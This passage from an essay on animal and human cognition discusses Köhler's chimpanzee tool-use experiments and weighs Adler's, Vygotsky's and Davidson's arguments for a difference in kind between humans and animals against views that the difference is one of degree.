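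The most famous trial involved Sultan and two hollow bamboo rods, one thin enough to fit inside the other. Neither rod was long enough to reach the fruit by itself. For more than an hour, Sultan tried one and then the other, dragged over a box that didn't help, and used one rod to push the other along the ground until it touched the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a rod as a hint, but it had no effect. He stopped the test and left the keeper to watch.

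The keeper reported that Sultan sat on the box and played carelessly with the rods. When he happened to hold them in a straight line, he pushed the thin one a little way into the thick one. He then ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana with the joined rods. This took less than five minutes. Köhler returned in time to see the rods come apart and Sultan immediately refit them. The next day Sultan again began by pushing one rod with the other, but he joined them within seconds. He later made a triple rod from three tubes.

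Sultan found the join while playing, and only one person saw it. Elsewhere Köhler refused to count it as insight when an ape broke off a piece of wood in play and used it afterwards. By that standard, the first joining of the rods should not count either. The evidence for insight is what Sultan did next. He ran straight to the fruit, which had been mostly behind him, and repaired the tool whenever it failed. On another day he was about to join two tubes when he stopped, looked at the other end of the thick one and dropped both. Köhler found that both ends of the thick tube were closed.

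The sharpened board is a better example of making a tool for a purpose. Köhler gave Sultan a tube and a narrow board slightly too wide to fit into it. Sultan tried to force the board in, then bit a long splinter from the side of the tube and tried it in the tube's other end, but it was also too wide. He went back to the board and gnawed one end from both edges, stopping to test whether it would fit. The wood was very hard, and when he got the board about two centimetres in, the tube kept falling off. He then sharpened the splinter instead, and it held in the tube.

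Gnawing wood brings no food and does not resemble reaching for it. Sultan nevertheless kept gnawing, worked almost entirely on the end that mattered and did not damage the intact opening of the tube. This is good evidence of means-end reasoning, although it comes from one performance by the ablest ape. Köhler remarked that Sultan was unusually bright that day and that he could not promise the same result again.

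### Stick and fruit in one glance

Köhler noticed that whether an ape used an object as a stick depended less on how closely it resembled a stick than on where it lay. Perceptual immediacy means that a solution depends on the animal perceiving the goal and the means together at the time it acts. The main evidence for it comes from the chimpanzees Tschego and Koko.

On the day after Tschego's first success, Köhler put her sticks against the back wall, four metres from the bars, where she could not see them and the fruit at the same time. He did everything he could to draw her attention to them. She looked straight at them and even stepped on them, but did not use them, although she had used a stick that morning. She took sticks without hesitation when they lay in the direction of the fruit, and readily ate whatever she could reach, so she had not lost interest in food.

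Tschego did fetch her blanket from the den behind her and flap at the fruit with it, which seems to contradict this account. Köhler pointed out that the door of the den was close to the bars, so she could see the blanket by turning her head slightly, without losing sight of the fruit. She also saw and used the blanket every day.

Köhler placed a stick behind Koko while the chimpanzee was straining towards the fruit. Koko turned round, looked at the stick, walked across it and did not use it. Köhler then moved it closer, covering Koko's eyes or taking him away for a moment so that the movement itself would not attract him. Once Koko could look from the fruit to the stick with a slight shift of his head or eyes, he suddenly fixed his gaze on the stick and used it. If the stick lay between him and the fruit, he generally picked it up on the way.

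Two animals are a small sample, and Köhler did not claim an absolute rule. An ape occasionally looked back, noticed a useful object some way behind and fetched it. The effect was strongest when the task was new. Once an ape had met the same conditions many times, Köhler found it hard to prevent a solution by separating the tool from the fruit.

Sultan's behaviour in a later test shows how this dependence weakens. Köhler hung fruit in a room and left a box out of sight round the corner of a corridor. Sultan had seen the box beforehand and had fetched a ladder from the same place the previous day, but he tried everything near the fruit first. Even walking past the box with Köhler did not remind him of it. Later, while tugging at a bolt on the door, he stopped for no visible reason, galloped down the passage and came back with the box. When he stopped, the open door hid the fruit from him and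 the box was round the corner behind him, so he was acting from memory, though only after a long delay.

Chimpanzees could also pursue fruit that was out of sight for a whole detour. Köhler threw a banana out of a high window while Sultan watched, then closed the shutter. By the time Köhler turned round, Sultan was already heading through the door and down the corridor to the playground, where he searched beneath the window. A dog solved a very similar problem. Gould and Gould stress that the animals in these detour tests already knew the rooms and could draw on that knowledge. Apes can therefore act on things that are out of view, and perceptual immediacy describes only how they tend to find new uses for objects.

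### Strings, towers and obstacles

The apes' mistakes also suggested that they relied on how things looked. If a string ran from the fruit to the bars, they pulled it at once, with their eyes on the fruit, which seems to show that they knew it was attached. To check, Köhler laid out several strings, only one of which was tied to the fruit. In four of five such tests, Sultan first pulled the string that seemed to offer the shortest route. His first pull was correct in only two of the five. Köhler allowed that Sultan might have been too hasty to look properly.

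Köhler then used a single string that was not tied to anything. When its end lay 15 centimetres from fruit three metres away, Sultan pulled it only in play. When the end lay two centimetres from fruit one metre away, he pulled it hesitantly while watching the fruit. A very hungry ape might pull the string even when there was an obvious gap between it and the fruit. Köhler doubted that "connection" meant much more to a chimpanzee than visual contact.

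Another example is Rana's attempt to swing on a climbing rope to reach some fruit. The rope was coiled round a beam. She got it to hang down, but it was still too short for her to swing far enough. She tried to improve it by working at the knot that held it to its hook, until the whole rope came away in her hand. She seemed puzzled, took it up to the beam and wound it slowly round her neck.

Stacking boxes revealed a similar gap. Köhler found that it posed two problems, not the one he had expected. The apes suddenly hit on the idea of bringing a second box to the first, but they struggled to make it stay there and would wave it about over the first as if they could barely see. They eventually built towers, including one of four boxes by Grande, by turning and shoving the boxes until nothing wobbled. They pulled down sound structures because of a harmless wobble, yet climbed on boxes balanced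 on one corner. Grande sometimes dragged away a box that was supporting the one she stood on, and was still doing so in 1916, after two years of practice.

Köhler called some of the chimpanzees' failures "good errors". When Chica found that a box was too low, she lifted it to head height and pressed it against the wall beside the fruit, as though it would stick. She had grasped that the box needed to be higher but not that it needed support, so her error is difficult to explain as random movement.

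Köhler expected the apes to find removing an obstacle easier than these other tasks and to do it at once. But when a cage stood between them and fruit just outside the bars, Grande, Tercera, Rana and Konsul reached round it or sat on it instead of pushing it away, even though others had shown them how. Sultan would take stones out of a box that was too heavy to drag, but when he tried to stand a box on a heap of rolling tins, he never cleared the tins away. Köhler warned against ranking these tasks by how easy they seem to people, because adults have done such things so often that they no longer notice the difficulty.

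### How far ahead the chimpanzees looked

A task can also require an animal to get one thing to get another. Köhler gave Sultan a stick too short to reach the fruit and laid a longer one outside the bars, to one side. After trying the short stick on the fruit and tearing at some wire, Sultan looked about, used the short stick to pull in the long one, and used that to get the fruit. Nueva, Grande and Chica also solved the task. Tschego had not solved it after more than an hour. Rana stretched her free hand towards the long stick while holding the short one in the other. Even when Köhler moved the short stick next to the long one, she carried the short one back and scraped at the fruit.

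The fruit itself could disrupt a plan that had begun well. Koko needed a box to reach a stick on the wall, and the stick to reach fruit on the ground. He dragged the box straight towards the stick, but when his path took him past the fruit, he swerved aside and used the box to rake it in. The next day he pushed the box up to the fruit and climbed onto the box, which took him further from the fruit. Köhler compared this to a short circuit. Koko's behaviour resembles that of the dog that could run round the fence for distant food but not for food right in front of her.

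Chica did better. She climbed on a box to take down a stick that hung from the roof, but this took her so long that she seemed to have forgotten why she wanted it. She stood for several seconds with the stick in her hand and her back to the fruit, then suddenly turned and hurried to the bars. The stick was the only thing in view that could have reminded her. She had kept a goal in mind that she could not see, although she had seen it not long before and still wanted it.

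Köhler thought that such behaviour reached only a little way into the future. In discussing the "time in which the chimpanzee lives", he held that preparation was clearest when the animal was getting ready for an act it already planned to perform. Sultan's work on the board fits this description. Köhler saw no need to credit an ape with an image of the future when it carried a bundle of weeds back to its den, although this looked like foresight.

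Köhler found better evidence that the apes remembered the past. He buried fruit while they watched, and they later found the exact spot and kept digging nearby for more. They remembered such places after half an hour, an hour and even a whole night. But an ape is not preparing for a later need when it digs up fruit because it remembers where the fruit is and wants it now.

Köhler proposed a direct test of preparation but never carried it out. The experiment would use two rooms to test whether an ape in one room would prepare for what it would need in the other. This would separate the preparation from the situation that called for it, which none of his own experiments had clearly done. Later researchers have run tests of this form.

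The apes at the station dug up roots with sticks, and Tschego drove her stick into the ground with her foot. Köhler was sure that they eventually searched for roots deliberately, but he would not say that an ape picked up a stick already planning to do so. He contrasted them with a person who makes a digging stick when not about to dig, and connected such preparation with the beginnings of culture.

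Köhler concluded that chimpanzees show intelligence of the same general type as humans, but that it is limited by their lack of speech and by their having few and weak images, by which he meant mental pictures of things that are not present. He agreed with Darwin about the type of intelligence, but the lack of speech is a difference in kind by Adler's definition. The shortage of images seems more like a difference in degree, and Sultan's sudden run down the corridor for a box he could not see suggests that chimpanzees have some.

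## The case for a difference in kind

Köhler thought that lack of speech and a limited grasp of past and future kept chimpanzees from even the beginnings of culture. Adler cited this judgement in his Chicago lectures of 1966. A year later, he argued in his book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* that humans differ from other animals in kind. He restated the argument in about 1975 in the essay *The Confusion of the Animalists*, after several laboratories had reported that chimpanzees could use signs much like words. "Animalists" was his name for people who think the difference is only one of degree. He accepted most of their evidence but not what they inferred from it.

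### Adler's four steps

Adler's essay has fifteen numbered propositions, but the central argument needs only four steps.

1. Animals have perceptual thought. They can think about things they perceive and, to a slight degree, about things they could perceive but are only remembering or imagining.
2. Some human acts require thinking about objects that nobody could ever perceive, such as justice or infinity. Adler calls the power to do this conceptual thought.
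3. A scientist should credit a creature with an unobservable power only if nothing less will explain its behaviour.
4. Perceptual thought explains everything that observers have seen animals do, but it does not explain everything that humans do. We therefore have reason to credit only humans with conceptual thought.

Lawmaking is one of Adler's best examples of a human act that needs conceptual thought. A law against theft depends on the ideas of ownership and wrongness, which nobody can perceive. A person can see a hand take an apple from a stall, but not that the apple belongs to the stallholder or that taking it is wrong. Adler also includes fine art and the design of machines that stamp out copies of a product. These examples are less convincing, because a blueprint is a visible drawing of a visible thing, and he does not explain what imperceptible object the designer must have in mind.

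Many psychologists objected that animals form concepts too. An animal that has found food on square mats will go to other square mats, even if they differ in size and colour. In his later book *Intellect*, Adler replied that this is only "perceptual abstraction", a learned tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. A person who has the concept of a triangle also understands what triangles are, and can work out, with no triangle in sight, that no triangle has a diagonal. Adler borrowed another example from the neurologist Karl Lashley. Recognising the letter A in different typefaces takes only perceptual abstraction, but recognising that an English sentence and a German one mean the same thing takes more, because the sentences need not look or sound alike.

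Adler wrote in his 1967 book that an animal never exercises a perceptual abstraction unless a suitable object is present. Judith Economos, a philosopher at the RAND Corporation, quoted this passage in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968) and was puzzled by it. Adler had defined a perceptual abstraction as a tendency to respond to things as they are perceived, so by definition it could not operate in their absence. His statement is therefore not evidence of what animals can or cannot do when the object is gone.

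### A tool kept for later

Adler rejected the old claim that only humans make tools, because apes make them too. He argued instead that only humans make tools for "remote but foreseeable contingencies", whereas animals immediately use what they improvise, "in the same perceptual context". This fits most of what Köhler saw, including Sultan gnawing a board to fit a tube.

If an ape took a stick to its sleeping quarters because it would need the stick in another room the next morning, Adler's claim about tools would be false, but his main thesis could still be true. The ape can perceive sticks and fruit, and Adler allows that animals can think a little about perceivable things that are absent. He also leaves making tools for later use out of his list of human acts that prove conceptual thought.

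Adler had already dealt with a similar case in *Language and thought* (1966), a lecture in the Chicago series. In delayed-reaction experiments, an experimenter prevents an animal from responding to an object it perceives, and the animal responds correctly after the object is gone. The delay is usually short but has occasionally lasted a day or two. Some psychologists thought the animal must have an idea of the missing object. Adler answered that a memory image would be enough.

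An ape that saved a tool would still require him to extend the "slight degree" of thought about absent things further than he seems to have intended, and to withdraw his statement in *Intellect* that other animals "live entirely in the present". But he could make both changes and keep the thesis that animals never think about what is imperceptible.

His claim that all other animals make things by instinct is weaker. His reason is that every member of a species builds the same nest or web, but among Köhler's chimpanzees only Sultan gnawed a board to a point. The philosopher Marie George also defends a difference in kind, but in *Humans and Apes* she accepts that the chimpanzees Jane Goodall watched stripping twigs to fish for termites had learned to do so.

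### One faculty or two

Adler took his rule of parsimony from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and treated Morgan's canon as a special case of it. In the 1966 lecture, he accused comparative psychologists of misreading the canon as an order to find only differences of degree. Some explained animal behaviour without ideas and then did the same for humans. Others needed ideas to explain human behaviour and so attributed them to animals. Adler thought both groups had assumed what they were supposed to prove. He wanted psychologists to explain animal behaviour as if they knew nothing about humans, and then to explain human behaviour separately.

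But explaining animal and human behaviour separately ignores their common descent. If two closely related species do the same thing in the same circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that each has its own. Adler says in *Intellect* that people use concepts to sort objects into kinds, while animals use perceptual abstraction. He therefore seems to use two powers to explain one achievement. A rival could propose a single power of thought that humans and animals share and that language extends in humans.

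The rival theory posits fewer faculties, but its defenders still need to explain how language could extend a power that deals with things like mats and bananas to ideas like justice. Adler avoids this problem by giving humans a second power, though he says little about how it works. Parsimony is a good way to choose between theories that explain the same facts equally well, but neither theory yet explains how anyone comes to think about justice.

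Adler's rule, like Morgan's canon, cannot prove that an animal lacks a power, yet he says that other species "totally lack" conceptual thought. Elsewhere in the essay he admits that another twenty or a hundred years of experiments might prove him wrong.

### Chimpanzees that use signs

In 1966 Adler thought no animal could name anything. He distinguished signals from what he called designators. Dark clouds are a signal of rain, because someone who sees them can infer that rain is coming. The word "cloud" is a designator, which names clouds whether or not any are in the sky.

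Adler argued that naming requires concepts, even in a two-year-old. A person can call the same animal a dog, a poodle, a mammal or a pet. The animal and its appearance stay the same, so the difference in meaning between these names must come from how the speaker conceives of the animal.

The chimpanzee experiments forced Adler to weaken his claim. The psychologist David Premack ran the most careful of them, in which chimpanzees made sentences by placing coloured plastic shapes in order on a board. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, reports that they learned rules of sentence construction and could understand new sentences. In the 1975 essay, Adler conceded that humans could teach chimpanzees to use signs as names and to form statements and questions with them. He now said that only humans name things that cannot be perceived and only humans produce grammatically complete sentences.

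This concession is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument. If naming a dog requires a concept, a chimpanzee that names a banana has a concept too. Adler could answer that his argument depended on giving several names to one object, so a chimpanzee with a single sign for bananas need not conceive of them in any particular way. But many two-year-olds would also fail that stricter test.

Adler proposed two tests for future experiments. One was whether a chimpanzee could learn a name from a description alone. A child who hears that kindergarten is a place where you go to play with other children can use the word before seeing one. The other was whether a chimpanzee could learn words such as "if" and "not", which connect or alter other words rather than naming anything. He said there was no evidence that chimpanzees could do either.

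Premack had already reported something close to both. His chimpanzee Sarah learned a shape that worked like "if-then". He also introduced the shape for "brown" by telling her, in shapes, that brown was the colour of chocolate, and she then picked out a brown disc when he asked for one. Critics replied that she might have learned rules for getting rewards without understanding the shapes as words. Even if Premack's reading is right, the result does not count against Adler's claim about imperceptible objects, because Sarah could see brown.

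Adler also emphasised the claim that no chimpanzee passed its signs on to another. He repeated it in *Intellect*, although Roger Fouts and colleagues had reported in the 1980s that a young chimpanzee called Loulis learned dozens of signs from other chimpanzees while the humans around him avoided almost all signing.

George has better evidence against the stronger claims for ape language. She cites an estimate that about 95% of what trained apes sign consists of requests. The utterances of the chimpanzee Nim averaged two signs, and those of the bonobo Kanzi barely more than one. The chimpanzee Lana typed several sentences on a keyboard until her keeper let her out of her room to share a Coke, and the researchers counted this as her first conversation. George argues that an animal can learn to produce symbols to get a drink in the same way it learns to press a button. She would be convinced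 if Lana could discuss whether Coke was good for her.

These figures make it hard to believe that apes talk as children do. They are weaker evidence about what apes can think, since an animal might have thoughts it has no wish to share. George asks why, in that case, apes never use their signs to learn more about the world. That is a fair question, but apes may lack the curiosity, or their trainers may have given them too few signs.

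### Bennett's reply to Adler

Adler counted Bennett as an ally because Bennett's book *Rationality* (1964) argued that only humans can think about the past or have general thoughts. In their correspondence, Bennett told Adler that he accepted the conclusion with less passion, perhaps because he thought that differences in kind shade gradually into differences in degree. Adler protested because he thought Bennett had denied that there were any differences in kind. Bennett had not meant that, and he pointed out that there are tall men even though they differ from short men only in degree.

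Adler needs a sharper boundary than this, and whether his definition gives him one depends on how we describe the trait. Chimpanzees have some ability to use signs but, as far as anyone knows, no ability to use a sign for justice, so they differ from humans in degree on the first description and in kind on the second. Economos noticed that the definition is also easy to satisfy, since under it a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Even if Adler is right that humans differ in kind from chimpanzees, he still has to show that the trait he has chosen matters more than others.

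Bennett chose a different trait. He thinks animals may be able to think only about what is "present and particular". A dog may hide from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. The kick has changed what the dog does, but the dog need only think that this man is dangerous, without thinking about yesterday. Bennett suspects that a creature can show that it is thinking about the past only if it has a language with something like a past tense, and that it can show it has a general thought only if it has words like "all" and "some". He calls this a hunch and says it puts more weight on language than he would like.

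By Adler's standard, a dog could think about yesterday's kick, because a kick is perceptible. An ape that saved a tool for the next day would therefore be stronger evidence against Bennett than against Adler, because the ape would show without language that it was thinking about something beyond its present surroundings. This would not entirely refute Bennett, because his examples concern the past and general truths, not the future.

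Someone might object that Bennett has described only what animals can show, and that they may have thoughts they cannot express. He doubts that we can separate having a thought so completely from being able to express it, but admits he does not know how the first depends on the second.

### Persons and things

Adler thought the answer had important moral consequences. In his view, only humans are persons, with inherent dignity and rights, and all other living beings are things. He argued that if cattle had even a little of this dignity, killing them for food would be murder and making them pull carts would be slavery. He still opposed cruelty to animals, because he thought it morally harms the person who commits it.

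He was more worried about what would happen to people if the difference were one of degree. In August 1967 he gave a lecture at Aspen called *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* and read a passage from the forthcoming book. He argued that, on a single scale of ability, the gap between the ablest and the least able humans might be wider than the gap between the least able humans and animals. If our higher place on that scale justifies butchering animals, an elite could justify enslaving other people in the same way. He asked what would be wrong in principle if the rulers of an overcrowded world decided to exterminate the less able half.

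This is a reason to care whether humans differ in kind, but it is not evidence that they do. The frightening conclusion also does not follow from a difference of degree. It would follow only if the right not to be killed depended on intellectual ability, and that right might instead depend on something all people share equally, such as having a life to lose.

Adler's standard could leave some humans without moral protection. A newborn baby shows no sign of thinking about justice, and some people with severe brain damage never will. Bennett raises this problem for any attempt to base our treatment of animals on a mental difference. The best answer he can find is that we owe these people special treatment because they belong to our species, much as we owe things to a friend because of a shared past. On this view, their protection comes from their relation to us and doesn't depend on Adler being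 right about conceptual thought.

### Vygotsky on speech and planning

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had argued for a difference in kind on different grounds in about 1930, in an account that appeared in English in *Mind in Society* (1978). He accepted Köhler's results and took them to show that practical intelligence can develop without speech. Human babies also solve simple practical problems before they can talk. Vygotsky thought that speech and practical intelligence have separate origins, and that the decisive moment in a child's development comes when the two join.

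His colleague Roza Levina gave four- and five-year-olds a version of Köhler's task, in which a sweet lay out of reach with stools and a stick nearby. One girl of four and a half climbed on a stool, said she could get the sweet from another stool, fetched that one and found it did not help. She then said she could use the stick, and knocked the sweet with it. Children talked more as a task became harder, and some could not manage the task when the experimenters stopped them talking.

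Vygotsky also described how young children draw a picture and then decide what it is, whereas older ones first announce what they are going to draw. In the same way, children's speech at first accompanies their actions and later comes before them, which is when it starts to work as a plan. Köhler's chimpanzees usually needed to see the stick and the fruit together, but a child can use the word "stick" to plan with a stick that is in another room. The child can then look for tools, prepare them and decide on the order of several steps before taking the first. Later the child plans silently instead of aloud.

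Unlike Adler, Vygotsky offers a mechanism, and his theory is easier to refute. If only speech frees thought from the visual field, an animal without speech should not be able to prepare for a situation it cannot see. An ape that saved a tool for the next day would directly contradict him. Sultan ran down the corridor to fetch a box he could not see, which already suggests that speech is not always necessary, though he took a long time to think of the box.

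The experiments with children are also less decisive than they look. Vygotsky gave few figures, and a child who says "I could use the stick" may be reporting a plan she has already formed. The failures of children who were not allowed to talk are better evidence that speech helps form the plan, but a small child may also do badly because an adult keeps telling her to be quiet.

### Davidson on belief and language

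The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied animals much more than Adler did. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. One of his arguments concerns a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has run up a different tree. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether, if the oak is the oldest tree in sight, the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. He argued that we cannot say, because a belief about an oak requires many other beliefs about trees, and nothing the dog does shows that it has them.

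This difficulty might mean only that our words describe the dog's belief badly. Davidson's main argument goes further. Its first premise is that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief. Suppose I think there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. If I am surprised, Davidson says, I notice that what I believed differs from what is so, and therefore I have a belief about my own belief. The second premise is that only language can provide the concept of belief. People learn that a belief can be false by talking to others about a world they share and finding that they disagree. Davidson admitted he could not prove that this is the only way to learn it.

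Bennett does not discuss Davidson in *Thoughtful Brutes*, but he comes close to accepting the second premise, because he knows of no persuasive evidence that any animal without language thinks about thoughts. When vervet monkeys hear repeated false alarms in one monkey's voice, they stop reacting to that monkey's alarms. Bennett says this shows only that they drop a response that no longer works, not that they take the caller for a liar. But he conjectures that many animals have beliefs and wants, so he must reject the first premise.

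He seems right to do so. A rat can expect a pellet, not get it and change its behaviour without considering that its expectation was false. If Davidson reserves the word "surprise" for creatures that do consider this, surprise requires the concept of belief, but he has not shown that having beliefs requires it too. The rats in the devaluation experiments stopped working for food that had made them ill, and we still need some word for the state that linked the lever to the food. Davidson could accept these results and object only to calling that state a belief.

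Critics often complain that Davidson's standard excludes infants. He accepted this for newborns, saying that a one-week-old baby is no more a rational creature than a snail. Three-year-olds are a harder case. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and whose mother moves it while he is away. Asked where the boy would look for the chocolate, the youngest children, aged three and four, generally pointed to its new place. If this was because they did not yet understand that a belief can be false, Davidson's standard implies that a three-year-old who says "the chocolate is in the cupboard" does not believe it.

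Some later experiments that track where children look, instead of asking them questions, suggest that children understand false beliefs earlier, but other researchers have had trouble replicating the results. Davidson himself later wrote that we lack a good vocabulary for describing a child's mind when it is partway to thought. If there is a partway stage, children acquire belief by degrees, and it becomes harder to insist that an animal must have belief either fully or not at all.

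## The case for a difference of degree

If children come to have beliefs gradually, some animals may have got part of the way too. Some writers who think that animals and humans differ only in degree credit animals with more than Adler did. They think that a chimpanzee reasons from means to ends as a person does, though in fewer steps and about fewer things. Others credit humans with less, and think that even our most impressive reasoning develops from the kind of learning by which Thorndike's cats came to escape from their boxes.

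These views support the same conclusion, but one weakens the evidence for the other. If association can explain how a person plans a journey, it can surely explain how the chimpanzee Sultan fitted a board into a tube, and what he did is no longer evidence that apes reason.

### Taking abilities apart

In *Towards a bottom-up perspective on animal and human cognition* (2010), the primatologist Frans de Waal and the neuroscientist Pier Francesco Ferrari complain that psychologists keep asking all-or-nothing questions, such as whether any animal can plan or imitate. They would rather ask how planning or imitation works, what simpler abilities it draws on, and which species have each of those abilities. Their approach adds a research method to Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ in degree.

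De Waal and Ferrari's best example is imitation. Many researchers had concluded that apes do not really imitate, partly because they had redefined imitation to require understanding the other individual's intentions. But in most of the experiments that apes failed, they were supposed to copy a human. When experimenters trained chimpanzees to demonstrate tool use, other chimpanzees reliably copied them. De Waal and Ferrari conclude that there are many more reasons why an experiment might miss a real ability than why it might find one that isn't there. That seems right about laboratory tests, but a visitor who watched Morgan's dog open the gate would have credited it with an ability it didn't have.

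De Waal and Ferrari make a similar argument about planning. Brain scans show that people use much the same brain areas to remember their own past and to plan. In rats, activity in a group of cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, predicts what the rat will choose next. From this they infer that rats and humans share brain mechanisms for memory and planning. But the rats were choosing which way to turn in a maze, and sharing these mechanisms with humans does not show that rats can use them to think about next week.

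An animal may also have all the parts of an ability without having the ability. De Waal and Ferrari point out that birds and bats evolved wings separately, but from the same inherited bones. A mouse has most of those bones too, and it cannot fly. If only humans combine the shared parts of planning into a plan for next year, they differ in kind as planners by Adler's definition, though he might call the difference superficial. De Waal and Ferrari leave open whether a species owes its special skills to new capacities or to new combinations of old ones. Their approach is therefore better as advice about what to study than as proof that the difference is one of degree. Some later work follows this advice. For example, *Animal empathy reconsidered* compares species by profiling each on several dimensions of empathy, instead of asking which ones have it.

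Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that animals can be placed on a single scale of cognition. Psychologists take traits such as planning and self-control from the study of humans and measure how much of them other species have. People ask whether crows are feathered apes, but never compare apes to crows in the same way. Barton and Barrett think that an animal's cognition depends on its particular body and senses, so species may differ in ways that a single scale can't measure. Their objection is strongest for distantly related species. A chimpanzee and a human have similar eyes and hands and can pick up the same stick, so it makes more sense to ask which of them does more with it.

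### Human thought as animal learning

Thorndike denied that his cats reasoned, but he argued in a 1901 essay, which he reprinted in *Animal Intelligence*, that the human intellect is an extension of the animal one. Humans form far more associations than cats do, form them faster and keep them longer. Human associations are also finer. A cat reacts to the whole scene inside the box, whereas a person can react to the bolt alone and apply what she has learned about bolts to a different door. Thorndike thought that ideas and reasoning emerge when there are enough of these fine associations, and that the human mind therefore only seems to differ in kind from the animal one.

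Cecilia Heyes, who helped to devise the belief and desire criteria, offers a more detailed theory in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn many distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what others think, from those around them. She uses reading as her model. People invented writing only about five thousand years ago, too recently for humans to have evolved a special faculty for reading. Yet children who learn to read acquire a fast, automatic skill that changes how their brains handle shapes on a page. On this account, the inherited differences are more modest: a more tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the learning, memory and self-control that other animals have.

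Heyes treats the inherited difference between humans and other animals as one of degree, but adult minds could still differ in kind. By Adler's definition, someone who can read differs in kind from someone who never learned. If conceptual thought is a cultural skill like reading, it separates most humans from chimpanzees but may also separate some humans from others, so Adler could hardly base human dignity on it.

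Anyone who explains human thought by learning processes that other animals share has to explain why apes cannot learn what humans do. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. An ape's vocal tract may partly explain this, but apes that learned signs used them mostly to ask for things. Heyes can reply that small differences in attention and learning add up over a long childhood. That is plausible, but it needs a detailed account of how those differences lead to thoughts about justice.

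*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review that draws largely on experiments with pigeons, proposes that some abilities supposedly unique to humans occur in other species. It also proposes that simpler processes, which other species share, may produce some of the behaviour that people think sets humans apart.

Experiments on sorting are harder for either side to explain. People quickly learn to sort pictures by one feature, such as stripe width, because they can put the rule into words. They learn much more slowly when they have to combine two features and no simple rule will do. Pigeons learn the two tasks equally fast. Monkeys, like people, do better when one feature is enough, but by a smaller margin. *Categorization*, a review of this work, says that the work "carries the headline of evolutionary emergence and discontinuity"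 and describes the human rules as explicit and based on language. A defender of degree can answer that the monkeys look like an intermediate step, but she must still explain how something that only resembled a rule became a rule that a person can state and teach.

### Choosing a stick without words

Suppose a chimpanzee sits behind bars with a banana outside. A short stick and a long stick lie beside the chimpanzee, and only the long one will reach the banana. It looks at the banana and picks up the long stick. If it reasoned its way to this choice, it did so without language, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of how such reasoning could work.

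The ape may have chosen the long stick without reasoning, because long sticks had brought it food before. An experimenter could test this by moving the banana closer, so that the short stick becomes the handier tool. If the ape then switches to the short stick, it has not just learned to prefer long sticks, though enough practice at both distances could still have trained it to switch.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives a rule for such cases in *Thinking without Words* (2003). According to Arruda and Povinelli's *Chimps as secret agents* (2015), the rule is that an action needs a psychological explanation only if nobody could have predicted it from the animal's surroundings and sensory input alone. If the ape's choice meets this condition, Bermúdez thinks the ape sees that one stick will reach and the other will not, rather than reasoning from premises. In his words, the likely results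 of its actions are "immediately perceptually manifest".

This account fits Köhler's apes, which did best when the stick and the fruit were in view together, but it is less helpful when the sticks are in one room and the banana is in another. Bermúdez also thinks that a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts, so on his view an ape can pick the better stick but cannot consider whether it had a good reason. Arruda and Povinelli object that his rule specifies when it is useful to explain behaviour as reasoning, but does not show that the animal has the capacities that reasoning needs.

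Elisabeth Camp, another philosopher, sets a stricter standard for the ape. She and Eli Shupe wrote *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals* (2017), a chapter on means-end reasoning. In an earlier paper, *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp argued that thinking about means is valuable when a creature can represent things that are not there to prompt it and combine those representations in new ways. An ape does both if it remembers a long stick in the next room and thinks of using it to reach the banana in front of it. Nicholas Mulcahy, Josep Call and Robin Dunbar (2005) found that gorillas and orangutans could choose a stick of a suitable length even when they could not see the sticks and the reward at the same time.

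Neither requirement involves language, and an animal can meet each to a greater or lesser extent. It may be able to keep the stick in mind for a minute or a day without seeing it, and to combine two things or ten. Of the accounts discussed here, Camp's therefore gives the clearest meaning to the claim that apes reason as we do, but to a lesser degree.

Gauker (2017), in *Visual Imagery in the Thought of Monkeys and Apes*, argues that psychologists wrongly consider only two explanations, trained responses and general rules that use general concepts. He proposes that animals think in images. An animal compares a new object with familiar ones and predicts what it will do by running a "mental movie" in which it changes into one of them. The ape with two sticks might picture the short one sliding out but not reaching the banana, then the long one touching it, which would not require a general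 idea of length.

Gauker uses this theory to explain why monkeys and apes solve some tool problems and fail others that look much the same to us. It might also explain one of Köhler's "good errors". When Chica pressed a box against the wall beside the fruit, she may have pictured it staying there, since an image of a box on a wall need not include anything holding it up. But a theorist can invent a suitable image for any success or failure after the event. To test the theory properly, researchers must work out beforehand which objects look alike to an ape and predict its mistakes from that.

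### Concepts as reusable parts

Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, ask whether animals use concepts when they choose between actions. They use "concept" to mean a part of a thought that the thinker can reuse in other thoughts, as a speaker uses the word "dog" in many sentences. Having concepts in this sense takes more than an ability to treat similar things alike.

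They illustrate the alternative with a Chinese restaurant where the waiter writes down dishes by number. 142 means "make Sichuan beef with rice", and 147 means "make beef in oyster sauce with noodles". Each number is a complete instruction, but no part of it stands for beef. To find out how much beef he needs, the chef has to look up every dish. If the waiter had written the orders in words, the chef could have seen at a glance that both dishes contain beef.

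As with the numbers, the ape might have a single representation of a far banana with a long stick beside it, linked to picking up that stick, with no separate part that stands for length. If the ape instead has a reusable concept of length, what it learns about sticks should also help it choose a rope or a plank. But Shea and colleagues warn that even wide transfer would not show that the ape has this concept, because an animal with enough separate representations could behave in the same way.

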